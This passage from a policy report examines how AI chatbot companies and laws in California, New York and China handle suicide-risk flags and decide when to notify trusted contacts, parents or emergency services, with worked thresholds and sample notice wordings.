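The first wording is a direct question about suicide, because someone who has suicidal thoughts but no plans for tonight might answer "yes" to a vague question such as "Are you safe?" The second lets the system offer help without arguing with her answer. The third is acceptable only if a counsellor will read the conversation.

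None of the studies described here tested these wordings, or compared telling users about a flag with saying nothing. A company could first try the wordings in simulated conversations. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* reports that clinicians using VERA-MH, a set of criteria for how chatbots handle suicide risk, agreed fairly well (0.77). But simulated users can't feel insulted or frightened, so the company would then need a trial with real people who consented and could reach a counsellor at any time.

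The trial could randomly assign users with moderate flags to different wordings, then compare how many answered the question, kept talking or accepted help. The trial would need about 1,470 users per wording to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a rise from 35% to 40% in the share who answer. A week later, the company could survey users on whether they had felt helped, judged or watched. It should report the results separately for people who turned out to be at risk and people who didn't, because a wording that reassures the tired student might make a suicidal student stop writing.

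## When to notify parents, trusted contacts or emergency services

If the student doesn't answer the chatbot's question, a reviewer may want someone who knows her to check on her. Unlike a helpline link, a notice tells another person that she may be suicidal, and nobody can take it back if it was wrong. Companies that send such notices have explained in some detail who receives them, but have said little about how sure a reviewer must be before sending one.

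### A contact chosen in advance

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature for adults that the company began rolling out on 7 May 2026. A user nominates one other adult, who has a week to accept. If the software detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. A small team of "specially trained" people then reviews the case, aiming to finish in under an hour. If they decide that the conversation may indicate a serious safety concern, the contact gets a short message with the general reason and a request to check in, but none of the conversation.

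OpenAI tells users on its help page *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* that their conversation won't go to human review unless they have seen a warning first. The warning gives the user time to call the trusted contact herself. She can also remove the contact at any time, but OpenAI doesn't explain whether doing so after the warning would stop the contact from being notified.

OpenAI's announcement refers to self-harm as the trigger for a notification, while its help page refers to suicide. The difference could affect whether anyone is notified about a person who injures themselves without wanting to die.

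The phrase "may indicate a serious safety concern" specifies how serious the concern must be but not how likely. Suppose the student's message has the split output, with a 45% chance of high risk. OpenAI's published wording would support one reviewer who sends the notice because the message may indicate serious danger, and another who withholds it because the harmless reading is just as likely.

The sample notice on the help page warns that OpenAI's systems "may not always interpret every conversation perfectly" and may not reflect what the user is feeling at that moment. But if every notice includes the same warning, a friend can't tell whether the reviewer was almost certain or undecided.

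The friend may be able to tell whether the student is at risk, because they can hear the student's voice and may already know about the statistics module. OpenAI's *Being someone's trusted contact* advises contacts to start gently, ask directly about suicide if they are worried, and call emergency services if the person may be in immediate danger. These are good reasons to notify a chosen friend at a lower probability of risk than would justify calling the police.

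A notice can still spread further than the user expected. If the contact can't reach the user, OpenAI suggests trying another trusted person, who may be someone the user didn't want to tell. The contact might also call the police. Suppose a needless notice does 5 units of harm and a needed one prevents 100, which gives a threshold of 5 ÷ 105, or 4.8%. If one needless notice in 20 leads to a police visit that adds 25 units of harm, the average harm rises to 6.25 and the threshold to 5.9%. The change is small in this example, but a company can't assume it is small in practice without knowing how often contacts call the police.

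Many people at risk will have no trusted contact, because some won't enrol and others have nobody to nominate. The feature is also unavailable in ChatGPT Edu, so it wouldn't cover the student if she was using her university's workspace. OpenAI tells users not to treat it as an emergency service, which is sensible because review alone may take an hour.

### Parents with linked accounts

OpenAI sends notices about a teenager to a parent or guardian who has linked their account with the teenager's. OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* says these notices are on by default. Specially trained reviewers check serious self-harm concerns and possible eating disorders before a notice is sent. Parents don't receive transcripts.

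Teenagers have less control than adults who choose a trusted contact. Either the parent or the teenager can unlink their accounts, but OpenAI tells the parent if the teenager does it. OpenAI also doesn't describe giving teenagers the advance warning that adults get. A 14-year-old who accepted the link because a parent insisted has therefore only weakly consented to every later notice.

In *Introducing parental controls*, OpenAI argued that alerting a parent was better than staying silent, even though some alerts might be false alarms. The company was also working out when to contact police or other emergency services, for example if it detected an imminent threat to life and couldn't reach a parent.

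Lauren Jonas, OpenAI's head of youth and families, said full-time employees review all flagged content and that the company aims to notify parents within an hour, according to Engadget's *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens*. Josh Golin, who runs the children's advocacy group Fairplay, wanted to know how many chats the company flags each day, how many people review them and how long each review takes.

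Common Sense Media, an outside organisation that rates technology for families, tested these notices between July and September 2026 and reported the results in *ChatGPT for Teens*. Its testers created more than a dozen teenage accounts and linked each to a parent account. They then held conversations of up to an hour that included explicit disclosures of suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating, but no parent account received a notice.

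Longer tests on two other accounts produced four notices.

| Account of a 13-year-old | Prompts | Prompts that psychiatrists judged to warrant crisis resources | Notices to the parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before OpenAI launched its teen version | 990 | 541 | Two, three hours and three days after the first crisis-level disclosure |
| After the launch | 450 | 251 | Two, each within the hour of testing on its topic |

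A parent needs to hear about a crisis once, not after every message, so these figures don't mean that OpenAI missed 788 crises. But the testers received no repeat notices as the disclosures continued, so a parent could have missed a crisis by overlooking a single email.

Common Sense Media concluded that notices seem to depend on an account's history and not on the severity of what a teenager writes. OpenAI replied that accounts must be linked for about three hours before notices can go out. The testers found that some of their new accounts had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer. The accounts that produced notices had longer histories and had also been linked for longer, so the tests can't fully separate the two explanations.

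A better test would link every account a day in advance. Testers could then randomly assign each account weeks of homework questions, weeks of sensitive conversations or no history, and make the same disclosure on all of them. If only the accounts with a sensitive history produced notices, the organisation's explanation would be right, and a teenager who disclosed suicidal thoughts for the first time would be poorly protected.

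Parents shouldn't be reassured by the absence of a notice, because OpenAI warns that the notices may not identify every concern. The notices that arrived also left out the time of the conversation. A mother who reads one at breakfast can't tell whether her son wrote the message last night or three days ago, and the right response may depend on which.

### Alerting parents when intent is ambiguous

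Meta announced in July 2026 that it would alert parents if a teenager's conversation with its chatbot, Meta AI, suggested a risk of suicide or self-harm. The alerts go to parents who use Instagram's supervision tools, at first in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada. A person reviews every flagged chat before Meta sends an alert. If the teenager's intent is ambiguous, Meta alerts the parent.

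This rule for doubtful cases is unusually clear, but it limits what the review can achieve, because the reviewer can stop only the alerts that are plainly mistaken. Suppose a reviewer reads 100 flagged chats and finds 10 clear cases, 50 clear false alarms and 40 that could be either. Suppose also that five of those 40 are real cases.

| Rule | Alerts sent | Real cases among them | Real cases missed |
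|---|---|---|---|
| Alert for clear cases only | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Alert for clear and ambiguous cases | 50 | 15 | 0 |

Meta's rule reaches five more teenagers but also sends 35 more needless alerts. It is worthwhile if missing a case is more than seven times as bad as alerting a parent unnecessarily. Many parents would probably accept that ratio, at least if a needless alert led only to a worried conversation.

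Some homes are dangerous, however. One of the teenagers Common Sense Media invented for its tests lived with an abusive father, and a tester wrote in one message that contacting a father would put the teenager in danger. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, a psychologist who supports parental notices for eating disorders, told Engadget that some parents may be contributing to the problem.

Suppose that in a safe home, a needless alert does 5 units of harm and a needed one prevents 50. In an unsafe home, any alert does 100 units of harm, whether or not the teenager was at risk. If *u* is the share of unsafe homes and *p* the chance that the teenager is at risk, an alert does more good than harm when

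(1 − *u*) × 50*p* > (1 − *u*) × 5 × (1 − *p*) + 100*u*

| Share of homes that are unsafe | Alert the parent above |
|---|---|
| 0% | 9% |
| 5% | 19% |
| 10% | 29% |
| 20% | 55% |

In the example of 100 chats, each ambiguous case had a 12.5% chance of being real. With these hypothetical harm values, alerting parents in the ambiguous cases would be right only if fewer than about 2% of homes were unsafe. The share of unsafe homes may be higher among teenagers whose messages software flags, since violence at home causes distress.

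Alerting the parent, which Meta describes as erring "on the side of caution", is cautious only if the parent is safe to tell. A more careful rule would have the chatbot ask again if the conversation is ambiguous, or ask which adult the teenager trusts, before anyone contacts the parent. If the teenager is in immediate danger, there may be no time to ask. A company could also let teenagers name a second adult in advance, such as an aunt or a school counsellor. In less urgent cases, reviewers could then notify that person instead if the conversation suggests that a parent is violent.

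Neither OpenAI nor Meta says that its reviewers are clinicians. Meta consulted more than 75 clinicians about the chatbot's replies, but advising on replies is a different task from deciding whether to alert a parent. In these announcements and help pages, neither company gives error rates for its notices. OpenAI could estimate its error rate by asking recipients a week later whether the notice was right, although some would not know.

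### People who never agreed

Samaritans Radar, an app released by the British charity Samaritans in 2014, shows why it matters whose consent a company obtains. People signed up to have the app scan the tweets of accounts they followed on Twitter and email them when a tweet seemed to show distress. The people who wrote the tweets had not agreed to this. A follower could be a close friend, but could also be a former partner or a bully, who would learn from the email when the writer was most vulnerable. The charity suspended the app within weeks, after objections about privacy.

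Trusted Contact reverses this arrangement by letting the person whose messages the software reads choose the recipient. A referral to emergency services doesn't require the user to choose a recipient. Meta is building a way to contact emergency services if an adult's or teenager's conversation with Meta AI suggests an imminent risk of suicide. It already contacts them about posts on Facebook and Instagram, and reports more than 19,000 referrals worldwide in the previous year.

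That is about 52 a day. The total shows that large-scale referral is possible, but not how many of the people were in danger, how many of them responders found, or whether the visits helped. To find out, Meta would need follow-up reports from emergency services, and many services may be unable or unwilling to share them. Meta could start with a sample from a few places where services agree to.

The systems differ most in what they ask of the person at risk and in what a mistake can do to them.

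| System | Who agreed | Threshold | If the reviewer is unsure | Cost of a wrong notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted Contact | The user and the chosen contact | Conversation may indicate a serious safety concern | No stated rule | A friend learns something private and worries |
| OpenAI's notices to parents | Parent and teenager, by linking accounts | Serious self-harm concern | General preference for alerting | Worry at home, or anger and violence if the home is unsafe |
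| Meta's alerts to parents | Families that use supervision | Chat suggests that the teenager may be at risk | Alert the parent | The same as for OpenAI's notices |
| Meta's planned emergency referrals from Meta AI | No advance choice described | Imminent risk of suicide | No stated rule | A police visit and possibly a hospital admission |

A company can reasonably act without consent to save a life, but under the harm values used earlier, a police visit required a probability above 20%. Meta's word "imminent" describes only how soon someone might act. Meta also needs to publish how certain reviewers must be, because a reviewer can think there is a small chance that someone will act tonight.

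### California and New York

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), which requires evidence-based measurement, leaves these choices to companies. An operator of a companion chatbot must have a protocol that includes referring users to crisis services if they express suicidal ideation, suicide or self-harm, and must publish details of the protocol. The duty to refer is the same whether the user mentions a passing thought or a plan for tonight, and the law does not require the operator to tell anyone else.

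SB 243 requires "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation", but it doesn't name a scale, define severity levels or link responses to levels. It therefore doesn't support Krishnan and colleagues' argument that such regulation is turning the distinction between passive distress and active planning into a compliance requirement. A severity scale would be one way to comply, and a well-tested yes-or-no classifier might be another. Krishnan and colleagues also make a clinical case for matching the response to the severity, which doesn't depend on the law.

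From 1 July 2027, operators must report each year how many crisis referrals they issued, along with their protocols for responding to suicidal ideation. An earlier version of the bill would also have required them to report how often they detected suicidal ideation and to undergo regular audits by an independent third party, according to the California Assembly. Without those requirements, the reports will be hard for the public to interpret. If a company reports 400,000 referrals one year and 200,000 the next, its users may be safer, or it may have raised its threshold. An auditor could tell which with the random checks described earlier.

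People harmed by a violation can sue for their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. The law doesn't penalize companies for showing a helpline unnecessarily, so a company that isn't sure whether to show one has good reason to do so. This incentive is reasonable because showing a helpline does little harm.

New York's law took effect earlier, on 5 November 2025. The New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025) requires "reasonable efforts" to detect and address suicidal ideation or expressions of self-harm, including a referral to crisis services. The attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day in penalties, according to Mitrani's *New York’s AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*.

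*New York Senate Bill S3008C* covers self-injury "with or without the intent to cause death". But Davis Polk's *California and New York launch AI companion safety laws* notes that the law doesn't explain what counts as an "expression" of self-harm, or what is "reasonable" beyond a referral. A company therefore can't tell from the law whether "I can't see the point of any of this" requires a referral.

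### China's final rules

China goes further by requiring companies to contact someone else. Five government bodies issued the rules on 10 April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July. They apply to services that imitate a human personality and offer continuing emotional interaction. A law firm's Japanese translation, City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), gives the full text. Article 13 sets out two responses:

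- If a user shows extreme emotional swings, the provider must promptly generate content that calms them and encourages them to seek help.
- If a user clearly shows that they are in a situation that threatens their life or health, such as carrying out self-harm or suicide, the provider must intervene and promptly contact their guardian or emergency contact.

Article 12 requires providers to collect necessary details such as the user's age and guardian or emergency contact, so the contact is part of registration. But with Trusted Contact, most users might never nominate anyone.

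Because of the word "clearly", an ambiguous message like the student's wouldn't trigger the duty to contact anyone, whereas Meta's rule resolves doubt the other way. The message might still require a calming reply if her emotions seemed extreme. The rules don't define "clearly" or "extreme", and they give no probability or middle level of risk.

The final text also doesn't require a person to take over the conversation. China released a draft in the last days of 2025, according to Singer and Sheehan's *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here’s What It’s Doing About Them* (2026). In cases involving suicide or self-harm, that draft required providers to bring in human operators and contact guardians or emergency contacts, according to Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?*. Article 13 of the final text calls for "necessary measures" such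 as providing assistance. Article 9 requires staff suited to the service's size and users, and a provider may have one of them join the chat, but no article requires it.

Law firms differ on when providers must contact a guardian or emergency contact. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) says, as the translation does, that providers must make contact promptly in life-threatening situations. 段, 王 and colleagues (2026), in *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界*, write that providers must do so "when necessary", which would leave more room for judgement. The difference matters to a teenager with a violent guardian, because the translation makes no exception for a guardian who is the source of the danger. Adults can presumably avoid this problem by choosing a safe emergency contact.

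If a violation endangers someone's life or health and causes harm, the fine is 100,000 to 200,000 yuan, or about $15,000 to $30,000 by Latham & Watkins' conversion. The maximum is only twice New York's highest daily penalty. In serious cases, authorities can also order a provider to stop offering the service, which is probably a stronger threat to a large company than the fine.

| | California | New York | China |
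|---|---|---|---|
| Refer the user to help | Yes | Yes | Encourage them to seek help |
| Contact someone else | Not required | Not required | Required if danger to life is clear |
| A person must take over the chat | No | No | No, though the draft called for escalation to one |
| Definition of moderate risk | None | None | None |
| Duty to state uncertainty | None | None | None |

The laws might not apply to the student's conversation. California excludes bots used only for certain purposes, including productivity, and China excludes study assistants that don't involve continuing emotional interaction. When a student starts by asking about regression and ends by describing despair, it is unclear whether either exclusion applies.

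### Stating the doubt in a notice

No law described here prevents a company from telling the recipient how sure its reviewer was. The recipient also needs to know when the person wrote the message and whether anyone has spoken to them since, and the company can share all of this without a transcript.

| Situation | Possible wording |
|---|---|
| Friend, meaning unclear | "At 11:40 last night, Maya wrote something that could mean exhaustion or thoughts of suicide. Our reviewer couldn't tell which, and she hasn't answered our question. Please talk to her today." |
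| Friend, meaning clear | "At 11:40 last night, Maya told our chatbot that she was having thoughts of suicide. Our reviewer is confident that she meant it. Please contact her now." |
| Emergency dispatcher | "Our reviewer believes that this person may act tonight. The evidence is her messages from the past hour. Nobody has spoken to her, and we couldn't reach her contact." |

The notice about unclear meaning reveals a little more than OpenAI's general wording, but it also avoids a false impression. A friend who reads only that Maya discussed suicide "in a way that may indicate a serious safety concern" will probably assume that she mentioned suicide, though the student in this example never did.

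Stating doubt could lead some friends to do nothing, as a vague caution might with reviewers, so the wording asks for a specific action. To test this, a company could randomly send the general or the specific wording to contacts, with their and the users' consent, and then ask both people whether the contact got in touch and whether it helped. Golin told Engadget that OpenAI should similarly try its parental notices with a smaller group first and check whether teenagers end up better off, as well as whether the flags are accurate.
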